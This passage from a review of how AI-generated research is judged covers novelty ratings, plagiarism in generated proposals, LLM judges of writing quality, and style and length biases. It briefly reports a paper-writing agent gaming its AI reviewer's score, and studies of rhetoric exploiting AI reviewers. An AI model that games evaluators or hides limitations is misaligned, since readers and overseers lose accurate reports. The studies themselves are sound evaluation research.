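### Rescoring ideas after researchers carried them out

Expert ratings of an idea can also change once someone has tried it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 of the earlier ideas (24 from the agent and 19 from people) to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on each. The researchers could adjust experimental details but not the core method. They wrote short papers, and 58 experts reviewed the papers and code blind.

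| Average novelty score (1–10) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's ideas | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Human ideas | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |

The scores of the agent's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, which erased the agent's original lead. The human ideas then scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

Running an experiment doesn't change whether an idea is new, so novelty scores must have fallen for another reason. A full paper and its code may have made overlaps with earlier work easier to see. Or disappointing results may have lowered every score, since the agent's ideas lost even more for effectiveness (1.88 points). The scores can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a judge calibrated on ratings of proposals would learn to reproduce a lead that vanished when other experts saw the finished work.

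### Searching for the source

The reviewers in the 2024 study had no particular reason to suspect copying, though 80 of their 298 reviews linked to existing papers. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that each document was plagiarized and to look for its source. The experts examined 50 generated documents: 36 new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' agent, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten example papers from The AI Scientist.

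A score of 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant that much of it combined two or three earlier works without credit. The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents a 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers whose work had allegedly been copied, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of all the documents. Most of the other claims remained unconfirmed because the researchers couldn't be reached.

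Showcased examples did no better than the new proposals. Two of the four examples published by Si and colleagues and three of the ten AI Scientist papers had confirmed scores of 4 or 5, compared with 7 of the 36 new proposals.

With 50 documents, the true rate could be from about 14% to 37%. The instruction to assume plagiarism may have made the experts too quick to see it, and authors asked whether a machine copied them aren't neutral. But the experts also had limited time and probably missed some sources. Nobody ran the same search on human proposals, so we can't tell from this study whether models borrow more than people do. Even so, a step-by-step match with an earlier paper is much stronger evidence about novelty than a rating from someone who didn't look for matches.

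### What automated searches miss

Si and colleagues' agent already included an automated novelty check. A model wrote search queries for Semantic Scholar until it had 100 papers or had searched ten times, then kept the ten most similar to the proposal. It compared the proposal with each one and discarded the proposal if any was substantially the same. The check removed only about 1% of proposals, and every document that the experts scored 5 had passed a check of this kind.

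A novelty check that searches the literature can fail because the search misses the source, or because the model is given the source but fails to detect the overlap. Gupta and Pruthi tried to separate these failures by having GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. These proposals should be easier to catch than accidental borrowing because each has a single known source, but Gupta and Pruthi still found the automated detectors inadequate.

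Better searching doesn't seem to be enough. Sternlicht and colleagues gave their judges five related abstracts per idea, which helped some judges, made no clear difference to others, and never brought accuracy close to 100%. They then built a judge on GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited web searches. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.78, 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts, and cost ten times as much.

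To find out why, they read ten cases in which the retrieved papers had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the reviewers had considered an idea novel because it combined two concepts. The judge also rated it novel until it was given a separate paper on each concept, then rejected it as a direct combination of existing ingredients. Yet combining known concepts is one of three forms of creativity that Shahhosseini and colleagues describe in their survey. In another case, the judge had correctly called an idea a mix of known components, but it reversed that verdict because none of the retrieved papers contained the whole mix, as if those papers were the entire literature.

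Purpose-built checkers did even worse. The AI Scientist's novelty agent, which searches Semantic Scholar repeatedly, and Idea Novelty Checker both scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest ordinary prompt, which cost as little as one thirty-second as much. The labels were based on reviewers' opinions, so a checker would lose points for finding a real source the reviewers had missed. That could account for a few errors, but probably not for gaps this large.

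### Comparing proposals with the following year's papers

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares generated ideas with later work instead of earlier work. The team's agents could search only papers published through 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of computer science. The team then checked how closely the proposals matched papers published in 2026.

A language model summarizes each document in five parts: contribution type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For every 2026 paper, a judge looks at the five most similar proposals and decides which parts match. Parts that rarely match count for more, with a weight of −log₂(p), where p is the share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper on that part. The weight is 1 if half of the papers match and 4 if a sixteenth do.

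On this measure, the proposals matched the 2026 papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The agents often found the same problems as researchers but seldom the same approaches.

A low match rate could mean that the agents had original ideas or that they had bad ones. To find out which, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers score 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing the source. Half of each group had a match on the other side. Scores run from 0 to 100:

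| | Contribution | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a match | 53.5 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 50.0 |
| Proposals with a match | 45.5 | 66.2 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| Papers without a match | 54.5 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 49.0 |
| Proposals without a match | 45.1 | 61.5 | 46.6 | 37.9 |

The team concludes that unmatched proposals are weaker directions, not opportunities that researchers overlooked. The scores for expected success support this, but unmatched proposals did about as well as matched ones on contribution and overall merit. The form had no separate score for novelty. These results are fairly good evidence that being unlike human work didn't make a proposal better, but weaker evidence that it made a proposal much worse.

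The blinding was also weak. Reviewers labeled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so a dislike of machine-written text could have lowered the proposals' scores. Reviewers also saw abstracts, and a finished paper's abstract usually reports that the method worked, which makes success easy to predict.

The match rate doesn't measure quality either. Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the matches. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 87.5% of decisions about problems and approaches and on 70% to 72.5% of those about motivations and plans. The test used 40 pairs, chosen so that about half matched on each part. In actual use, the judge finds the same overall idea in fewer than one pair in a thousand, so the test gives little indication of how many real matches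 the judge misses.

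## Writing-quality scores checked against expert readers

A language model's writing-quality scores need to be checked against competent readers' judgments, even though the task looks easier than judging novelty. It looks easier because the model can assess the text without searching the literature.

### What the prompts cover

*DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written literature reviews, has the judge rate structure from 1 (no clear connections between sections) to 5 (smooth transitions and no redundancy). A judge can check much of this by comparing neighboring sections. *EpidemIQs* (2025), which presents a system that writes epidemiology papers, uses a single 0–10 score for both clear writing and comprehensive sections, so a longer paper could score higher without being easier to read.

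### PaperOrchestra's automatic raters

*PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that writes a paper from a summary of an idea and a log of results. The system was tested on 200 published papers, half from ICLR and half from CVPR, a computer-vision conference. A model turned each paper back into a summary and log, and PaperOrchestra and two simpler systems wrote new papers from these. All the versions of a paper report the same experiments, so their scores should differ mainly because of the writing.

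| Rater | What it reads | What it produces | Checked against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation rater | Reference lists of the new and original papers | Overlap, with essential references counted separately | No |
| Literature-review rater | Introduction and related work | 0–100 on six qualities, including organization and writing | No |
| Two AI peer-review systems | Whole paper | 1–4 for clarity, presentation and other qualities, plus an overall score | No |
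| Side-by-side judges | Two versions of a paper, in both orders | Win, tie or loss for the literature review and for the whole paper | Yes |

The literature-review rater gave these average scores for organization and writing:

| Judge and conference | Human original | Single model call | The AI Scientist | PaperOrchestra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, CVPR | 74.3 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 83.7 |
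| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ICLR | 80.5 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5, CVPR | 76.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5, ICLR | 77.2 | 77.8 | 76.6 | 78.7 |

GPT-5's average scores all fall within about three points of each other, so they barely distinguish the human papers from any of the generated ones. Gemini scored PaperOrchestra's versions higher than the human papers at both conferences, and at CVPR it scored even the versions from a single model call higher than the human papers. Gemini also wrote the generated versions, so self-preference may have raised their scores.

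For the human check, 11 AI researchers made 180 blind side-by-side comparisons. On whole papers, GPT-5's verdicts correlated with the researchers' at 0.65 and Gemini's at 0.57. On literature reviews, the correlations were only 0.28 for GPT-5 and 0.09 for Gemini, and Gemini's is indistinguishable from zero. Yet the two models' verdicts on literature reviews correlated with each other at 0.57, so the models seem to apply similar criteria that the researchers don't. The researchers also answered separate questions about clarity and readability, but the published correlations cover only the two final verdicts, so the check doesn't validate any clarity score.

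The language-model judges picked the right winner overall but exaggerated its lead. On literature reviews, PaperOrchestra's win rates exceeded those of the simpler systems by 88 to 99 percentage points when the models judged, compared with 50 to 68 points when researchers did. The researchers also preferred the human original to PaperOrchestra's literature review 57% of the time.

Song and colleagues concluded that the judges reward visible structure, such as paragraphs laid out as problem, gap and solution. The researchers preferred dense, factual text with a narrative. This fits the numbers, but it comes from reading examples, not from a controlled change of style.

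PaperOrchestra also uses an AI reviewer while writing, revising each draft in response to it and generally keeping a revision only if the score rises. The side-by-side judges preferred the revised drafts 79% to 81% of the time and never preferred the unrevised ones, but no people made that comparison. In early tests, the revising agent raised its scores by listing missing comparisons as limitations. The team then told it never to state a limitation explicitly, which prevents this but also removes information that readers need.

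### Expert comparisons in LitReview Arena

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check on full literature reviews in *LitReview Arena*. They took topics from more than 3,000 well-cited AI surveys and collected drafts from people and nine AI systems. An expert saw two anonymous drafts on the same topic, in random order, and chose the better one on each of five dimensions. They could also call a tie or mark both as bad.

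The 105 experts had all written AI papers, and each judged topics in areas they knew. They could look up the cited papers and had to explain their choices in writing. They were told not to reward fluency or a high citation count. The project collected about 3,000 judgments, each covering all five dimensions.

Zhao and colleagues converted the choices into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a draft rated 400 points above another should win about ten times out of eleven. They then had Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, judge 500 of the comparisons with a simple prompt. In the table, the rank correlation compares the judge's ranking of the ten sources with the experts', and the last two columns show agreement on individual comparisons.

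| Dimension | The better draft... | Rank correlation | Judge and experts agree | Experts agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | cites more of the important work | 0.552 | 59% | 83% |
| Claim support | backs its claims with suitable citations | 0.442 | 55% | 56% |
| Paper structure | organizes earlier work so that its relationships are clear | 0.467 | 60% | 64% |
| Research suggestions | identifies important, non-obvious gaps | 0.430 | 62% | 56% |
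| Overall utility | is the better starting point for a researcher | 0.467 | 61% | 86% |

The evidence is thin for Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the judge does moderately well on coverage and poorly on synthesis. With only ten sources to rank, the difference between 0.552 and 0.467 could easily be due to chance, and on individual comparisons the judge agreed with experts slightly more often about structure than about coverage. Experts also often disagreed with each other about structure. The judge's failure is much clearer on overall utility, where experts agreed with each other 86% of the time.

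Of the five dimensions, structure is the closest to writing quality, and it concerns how a review organizes a field. None of the dimensions assesses whether individual sentences are clear.

### The reversal on overall usefulness

Experts ranked the human drafts first on every dimension. On overall utility, they rated the human drafts at 1,669 and GPT-5.2, the best AI system, at 1,449. The AI systems won 208 (23%) of the 904 decisive comparisons with human drafts. The uncalibrated judge rated the human drafts at 310, eighth out of ten, and GPT-5.2 at 2,490.

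Nearly all of this disagreement is about the human drafts. In the published ratings, the correlation between the judge's and the experts' rankings is 0.97 for the nine AI systems alone and 0.64 when the human drafts are included. The published correlation of 0.467 may be lower because it uses only the 500 sampled comparisons. A developer could therefore find that this judge ranks AI systems almost exactly as experts do, and then be badly misled by its comparison of those systems with people.

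The team calibrated the judge by adding examples to its prompt, including similar comparisons paired with the experts' verdicts and research suggestions taken from human drafts. The correlation rose from 0.467 to 0.792 on overall utility and from 0.467 to 0.649 on structure. Randomly chosen examples raised the correlation on overall utility to 0.634, about half the full gain.

The team published no new rating for the human drafts, but the correlations limit how low the calibrated judge could have ranked them. If the rankings cover the same ten sources, the correlation of 0.792 with Qwen3 as the judge is compatible with any position from first to sixth, while the 0.976 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is possible only if the human drafts came first or second. Calibration therefore seems to have corrected the reversal with Claude, but may have done so only partly with Qwen3. The added research suggestions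 all came from human drafts, so they may have taught the judge to recognize human writing as well as good suggestions.

The reversal is also weaker evidence about judges in general than it appears. Without calibration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.809 on overall utility and GPT-5.4 reached 0.770, about as high as the calibrated Qwen3. By the same arithmetic, neither could have ranked the human drafts below sixth.

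### Two papers graded by researchers who had studied the same questions

Even a well-matched expert usually knows less about a paper's question than someone who has spent months on it. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recruited the researchers who wrote two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions as graders. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each submission, six days and $3,000 of model usage. It then wrote its own paper without seeing the original.

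One question was whether changing a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The other required a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. The authors rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. For clarity, the personality paper got 1 out of 4 and the detector paper got 2.

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called its prose "dense and heavily hedged". Viet Nguyen found the detector paper full of irrelevant engineering details and wrote that it was "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important". Both read rewritten drafts, because the team had found the agent's earlier ones inscrutable and had asked for more accessible versions.

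Model judges also reviewed these papers. The agent sent its drafts to outside services and to a second agent that saw only the PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The second agent never recommended acceptance, but it mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the human authors rejected outright. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts.

In its final review of the personality paper, the second agent objected to "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers", so a model judge can notice this fault. On the detector paper, the closest match the team found to Nguyen's complaint about irrelevant detail was a criticism of the experiments. The published comparison covers verdicts and criticisms but not clarity scores, so it doesn't show whether a judge would have scored the writing as low as the authors did. Kirgis and colleagues point out that rejecting two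 bad papers doesn't show that a judge is accurate.

Machine feedback may have made the prose worse. When a review criticized the evidence, the agent tended to narrow its claims and add caveats instead of designing a better experiment. Many rounds of this would produce roughly the kind of text Africa described.

The graders had their own answers to the same questions. They also knew that an AI system had written the papers, which could have affected their judgments. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) found that readers with machine-learning expertise struggled to identify machine-written abstracts, but that their beliefs about who wrote an abstract affected their ratings. Two cases can show that this kind of failure happens, but not how often.

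### Testing whether readers can find the finding

A paper can be grammatical and well connected throughout, yet give a minor coding detail as much space as its main result. Noticing this takes knowledge of the field. Nguyen, for example, could see that a trick for relabeling the data had no bearing on how the method worked. A judge that looks for headings, transitions and definitions may find all of them and give a high score. A language model can also search a long text without tiring, so a buried result is probably easier for it to find than for a person. Both explanations are plausible, but these studies don't test them directly.

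Fluency is still a benefit. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters tended to find scientific texts clearer after a language model had revised them. Models seem to have more trouble making a whole document fit together. In *SurveyWeave* (2026), three of the system's own developers gave 25 of its literature reviews an average score of 4.28 out of 5, but even they often complained about abrupt changes of topic and missing overviews.

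*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) measured writing complexity with a standard readability formula and tested whether more complex writing goes with better research. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers written without a language model, but a lower chance among papers written with one. A judge that rewards elaborate prose could therefore be misled. Model reviewers don't praise clarity indiscriminately, however. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that machine-written reviews at ICLR 2026 listed clarity as a strength 32% less often than human reviews did.

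A more direct test would give readers a task instead of a rating scale. They could have five minutes to mark the sentence that states the main claim, then describe the method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Graders would check the description against the code, since a generated paper has no human author who could confirm it.

The review form that Kirgis and colleagues used has reviewers restate the paper in their own words. One reviewer, Nguyen, could state the detector paper's two main findings but couldn't tell which of two existing methods its recommended detector used, because the main text and an appendix described different procedures. His response is much more informative than a clarity score of 2, because it identifies what he didn't understand and which parts of the text confused him.

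*SurveyBench* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) automated a similar idea for literature reviews. A model answers quiz questions using only passages from the review and must cite the passages that support each answer. An answer without enough support scores zero. The machine-written reviews were fluent and well structured, but they fell well short of human ones, especially on questions specific to the topic. However, software finds the relevant passages before the model answers, so the quiz tests whether a review contains the answer. A review could pass even if a human reader would never find it.

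## Experiments that change length and style but not content

Song and colleagues suspected that their judges reward visible structure, but their examples differed in more than structure. A more direct test is to rewrite a text in several styles without changing its content and have the judge score each version.

Checking whether longer papers get higher scores doesn't work as well, because a longer paper may contain more experiments or a fuller comparison with earlier work, which a good judge should reward. Comparing the judge with experts helps a little. In *Style over Substance?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) found that text length and linguistic complexity were more closely associated with ChatGPT's evaluations of research than with experts' in many fields. That could be a length bias, but ChatGPT may also just give more credit than experts do for the extra content in long papers. Comparing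 scores for two versions of the same paper with the same methods and results rules out the second explanation, provided the rewriting didn't change the content.

### SciStyleBench

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, applied this design to research ideas. Their benchmark, SciStyleBench, takes 600 ideas from NeurIPS and ICLR papers. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, produced the variants of each idea, 15 in all:

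| Group | Versions |
|---|---|
| Reference | The original, a paraphrase, and a plain version without rhetoric |
| Style only | Verbose, grand narrative, overconfident, emphasis on novelty, emphasis on applications |
| Substance | Hollow (support removed, persuasive tone kept), flawed (logical weaknesses added), enriched (substantive information added) |
| Mixed | Hollow with grand and novelty framing; flawed and overconfident; enriched and verbose; grand, novelty and application framing together |

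Judges score each version of an idea for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity in three settings. They see the idea alone, with titles and abstracts from a fixed pool of papers for its field, or with titles and abstracts of the 50 papers most relevant to it. All versions of an idea come with the same papers.

The style bias index is meant to show how far a score moves when only the style changes. In the formula, each word stands for the score of that version, and the average covers all ideas and all five qualities:

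style bias = average of |(styled − plain) − (paraphrase − plain)|

The substance recognition rate covers pairs in which one version has better content, such as enriched against plain or plain against flawed:

substance recognition = pairs in which the better version scores higher / all such pairs

The adversarial win rate is the fraction of pairs in which the judge prefers a strong idea in plain prose to a weak idea in persuasive prose.

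Ji and colleagues call the plain version their neutral reference, but its score cancels out of their style bias formula, which reduces to |styled − paraphrase|. If a judge gives the plain version 5 and both the verbose version and the paraphrase 7, the formula gives zero, even though the judge scored the verbose version two points higher than the plain one.

The index also counts random variation as bias. If a judge has no preference about style, but its scores for the same text vary between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, two scores will differ by about 0.56 on average, almost exactly the published baseline of 0.566. The judges may well be biased, but measuring how much of that baseline is bias requires comparing repeated scores for identical text.

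### Baseline results and the style detector

Averaged over four general-purpose judges and the three settings, style bias was 0.566, substance recognition was 0.504 and the adversarial win rate was 0.554. The last two measures count a tie as a failure, so values near 0.5 don't necessarily mean that the judges chose at random. A judge that scored the better version higher in half of the pairs and tied the rest would get 0.5 without ever preferring the worse version.

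With the fixed pool of literature, OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had a style bias of only 0.08, but its other two scores were zero. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the model giving nearly every version the same score, and they warn that low style bias means little by itself.

The rhetoric and framing versions moved ideas by 1.9 places in the rankings on average, compared with 2.9 for the substance group and 3.7 for the mixed versions. The 1.9 is the most relevant figure for style, because three of the four mixed versions also change the content, and a good judge should rank those differently. Restyling also changed which ideas a judge would select, by 4.6% for the top 5 and 15.9% for the top 30.

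Of the five scores, clarity changed most (1.19 points), followed by feasibility (0.70). If these figures cover the same judges and settings as the overall average, the scores for novelty, significance and rigor changed by only about 0.31 on average. Some change in the clarity score is justified, since a verbose or grandiose version may be harder to follow. It's much harder to justify a change in the feasibility score.

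The team then added a style detector, a small language model that reads the idea before the judge does. It names the style, estimates how far the text departs from neutral prose and adds an instruction, such as not to reward rhetorical elaboration. The judge itself stays the same. The table gives each judge's average over the three settings, first alone and then with the detector:

| Judge | Style bias | Substance recognition | Adversarial win rate |
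|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.57 | 0.12 → 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.83 |
| Average | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.76 | 0.55 → 0.90 |

All three averages improved, but style bias improved least and got worse for the two largest judges. Oddly, the tool was built to remove style bias but mostly helped judges recognize substance. The detector may have learned to recognize the hollow and flawed versions in SciStyleBench, the only benchmark the team tested it on. Llama-3.1-8B also lowers the baseline averages a lot. Without it, they are 0.62 for substance recognition and 0.70 for the adversarial win rate.

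Simply telling the judges to consider style made almost no difference (0.58, 0.55 and 0.57). When a strong general-purpose model, rather than the trained detector, wrote the style notes, the adversarial win rate rose to 0.85, but style bias rose to 1.00.

When the judges were given the 50 most relevant papers, their average style bias fell from 0.73 to 0.32, mostly because of Llama, but their substance recognition also fell, from 0.54 to 0.44. Both measures would fall if scores moved less for any reason.

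Two annotators checked whether the rewriting had preserved the content, using 40 pairs for each type of rewrite. They found the substance unchanged in 97.5% of the paraphrases, 92.5% of the verbose versions and 87.5% of the versions that combined grand, novelty and application framing. The verbose versions are supposed to add detail, and some of that detail is probably content. If a judge raises its rigor score because the longer version explains a step the original left out, that isn't length bias.

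### Correcting for length with a regression

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known correction for length bias, which was developed for chatbot evaluation. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The paper showed that length could easily distort the result. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

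Their correction starts by modeling the probability that the judge prefers an answer:

P(win) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model term is the difference in general quality between the two models, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is

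φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences)

where φ is a coefficient fitted to the judge's verdicts. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra word matters less as the gap grows. After fitting the model, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate as if both answers were equally long.

Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is 0.8. The predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.4), or 60%. Removing the length term lowers it to logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

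The correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98.

But the regression can't separate padding from useful content that makes an answer longer. If longer papers in a collection report more experiments, the correction removes some of the credit for those experiments. The regression also needs many comparisons for each model, whereas MLR-Bench compared whole papers on only ten tasks.

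### Padding versus completeness

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tried to separate the effects of length and content in an experiment run between April and June 2025. For 50 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered a question and then expanded its answer without adding facts, from 64 words to 178 on average. Another 25 pairs set a full answer of about 485 words against the same answer cut to roughly 40% of its length. A judge that scores content rather than length should prefer the full answer in these 25 pairs but not the padded one in the other 50.

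Padding preference is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The middle column gives the results when the judge had to reason step by step and fill in a rubric, and saw each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Padding preference, simple prompt | Padding preference, reasoning and rubric | Chose the full answer over the cut one, simple prompt |
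|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

All five judges recognized a more complete answer, but three also rewarded padding under the simple prompt. All five tended to favor the longer answer under the more elaborate prompt. That prompt also raised Claude's agreement with human graders on ordinary chat answers from 58% to 70%, so a change can improve a judge's overall accuracy while worsening its length bias.

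In 16 of the 50 pairs in the padding test, the padded answer was actually shorter than the original. Soumik counted these pairs by actual length, so in about a third of the test the longer text wasn't the padded one. In the other test, an answer that stops partway through is easy to spot, which may have helped the judges. Claude's −0.12 is a margin of only six pairs, which could be chance.

Formatting had a larger effect than length. When the content was the same, four of the five judges strongly preferred headings and bullet points to plain prose. On a subsample of 30 pairs, these four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. Developers who use judges to compare generated ideas should therefore put all the ideas in the same format.

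*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used cruder padding, adding the same generic text every time, so the extra words were almost certainly worthless. It reported a verbosity bias score of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small judge, and about 0.13 for much stronger models from MiniMax.

Attempts to remove length bias can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. An older reward model favored wordy correct answers to maths problems. Several newer ones penalized them, sometimes enough to prefer a concise wrong answer.

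*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports findings that seem to conflict with these results. It found verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges tested, including Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini models from the table above. Because the judges overlap, the difference probably comes from the measure. Norman and colleagues took ordinary chat answers and correlated the difference in length with the judge's verdict. Such answers also differ in quality, so the correlation can hide a preference for padding if the longer answers are worse in other ways. Length barely predicted verdicts on those answers, but a judge could still prefer the padded version of a single answer. Norman and colleagues warn against generalizing their result to other rubrics and tasks.

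### Rewriting full papers

A 178-word chat answer is a poor substitute for a research paper. For *Style over Substance?*, Claude Opus 5 wrote four versions of each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of which had been accepted: one confident, one hedged, one with vocabulary and phrasing typical of native English writers, and one with vocabulary and phrasing typical of non-native writers. It was told to preserve each paper's content, structure and length and to keep the English grammatical. Six judges then reviewed the versions one at a time. The table compares the confident and hedged versions and excludes ties. A version counted as accepted by a judge if it scored above 4.5 out of 10.

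| Judge | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

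Every judge scored the confident versions higher. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL almost never changed a decision, but only because they scored nearly every paper far above the cutoff of 4.5. Claude's average score was close to the cutoff, so a small change in score often changed its decision.

Some of the changed decisions are noise. Gemini's scores for an identical paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, and it accepted about 11% of papers only in the native version and another 11% only in the non-native one. The difference between the last two columns is therefore the better measure of the effect. It is about 18 percentage points for Claude and 5 for Gemini.

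None of the judges showed a significant preference for native or non-native phrasing. To check that the test could detect such a preference, the team told three judges to give substantial weight to linguistic style, and all three then clearly favored the native versions. The non-native versions contained no grammatical errors, so the result doesn't show how judges treat badly written English.

The confidence effect seems to be mostly a penalty for hedging. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and all six judges scored them below the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. In a follow-up with three of the judges, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered every judge's scores, while removing emphatic words had a significant effect only on Claude's.

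Whether this is a bias depends partly on what the hedges mean. "Our method may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "our method improves accuracy," even above the same table of results, and a reader who takes the authors at their word should be less impressed by it. The team did not have people review the rewritten papers, so the experiment can't show whether judges react to hedging more than human reviewers do. Still, the methods and results were the same, so a judge that based its scores on them should have given nearly the same scores.

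The same pattern appears with short answers. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with an expression of uncertainty. A developer who tunes a paper-writing system to raise its scores from such a judge could easily train it to omit useful caveats.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), two models rewrote 60 ICLR 2026 papers under four different prompts. All three reviewer models raised their scores more often than they lowered them, but some of the edits were substantive, so the increases can't be attributed to style alone. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) points out that earlier rewriting studies mostly looked for revisions that raise scores, which can show that a judge is exploitable but exaggerates the effect of an ordinary change in style. The paper itself rewrites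 full manuscripts while preserving the methods and results, and keeps every outcome, including the lower scores.

We don't yet know how padding affects a full paper's score, because *Style over Substance?* held length constant and the 60-paper study let content vary. Both started from conference submissions rather than AI-generated papers. A suitable test would lengthen AI-generated papers by repeating background material and, separately, remove an experiment while keeping the length the same. A good judge would give no credit for the repetition and would lower its score for the missing experiment.

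### Elaboration and originality scores

Extra detail can also raise scores for qualities other than writing, such as originality. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,813 answers to a standard creativity test in which people list unusual uses for a shoe or a fork. Of these, 1,265 came from 81 students and the rest from ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Students tended to name a use, while ChatGPT often explained it as well. The researchers had GPT-4o score every answer for originality from 1 to 5, then cut each answer to its core idea and had GPT-4o score it again.

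| Source of the answers | Human raters, full answer | GPT-4o, full answer | GPT-4o, core idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.99 | 3.49 | 2.06 |
| More creative students | 2.11 | 3.07 | 2.78 |
| Less creative students | 1.96 | 2.37 | 2.04 |

GPT-4o rated ChatGPT well above both groups of students when it scored the full answers. When it scored only the core ideas, ChatGPT's average fell by 1.43 points and the more creative students scored highest, as they had with the human raters. GPT-4o's apparent preference for its own ideas was therefore largely a preference for elaborated ones.

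Each rater's own scores determined which students counted as more creative, which slightly complicates comparisons with the two student groups. But GPT-4o's reversal remains when the groups are combined. With the groups weighted equally, the students average about 2.7 against ChatGPT's 3.5 for full answers, and 2.4 against 2.1 for core ideas. The shift is weaker for two specialized scoring models in the same study. On core ideas, one scored ChatGPT level with the students as a whole and the other still scored it slightly higher.

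Cutting an answer to its core can also remove something original. In an example that Domanti and colleagues take from earlier research, the full answer describes a portable Zen garden made from a shoe filled with sand and pebbles, with a rake made of toothpicks. The core idea is only a portable Zen garden, which leaves out the toothpick rake, arguably part of what makes the idea clever. The human raters saw only the full answers, so the study doesn't show how much their scores would have fallen for the shortened versions.

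The effect may differ in size for research proposals, which are much longer than descriptions of uses for a shoe, but the risk probably remains, since a generated proposal can surround a familiar idea with plenty of detail. One check is to score both the full proposal and a one-sentence statement of its idea, then look closely at proposals that score as novel only in the full version.

### Invented author credentials

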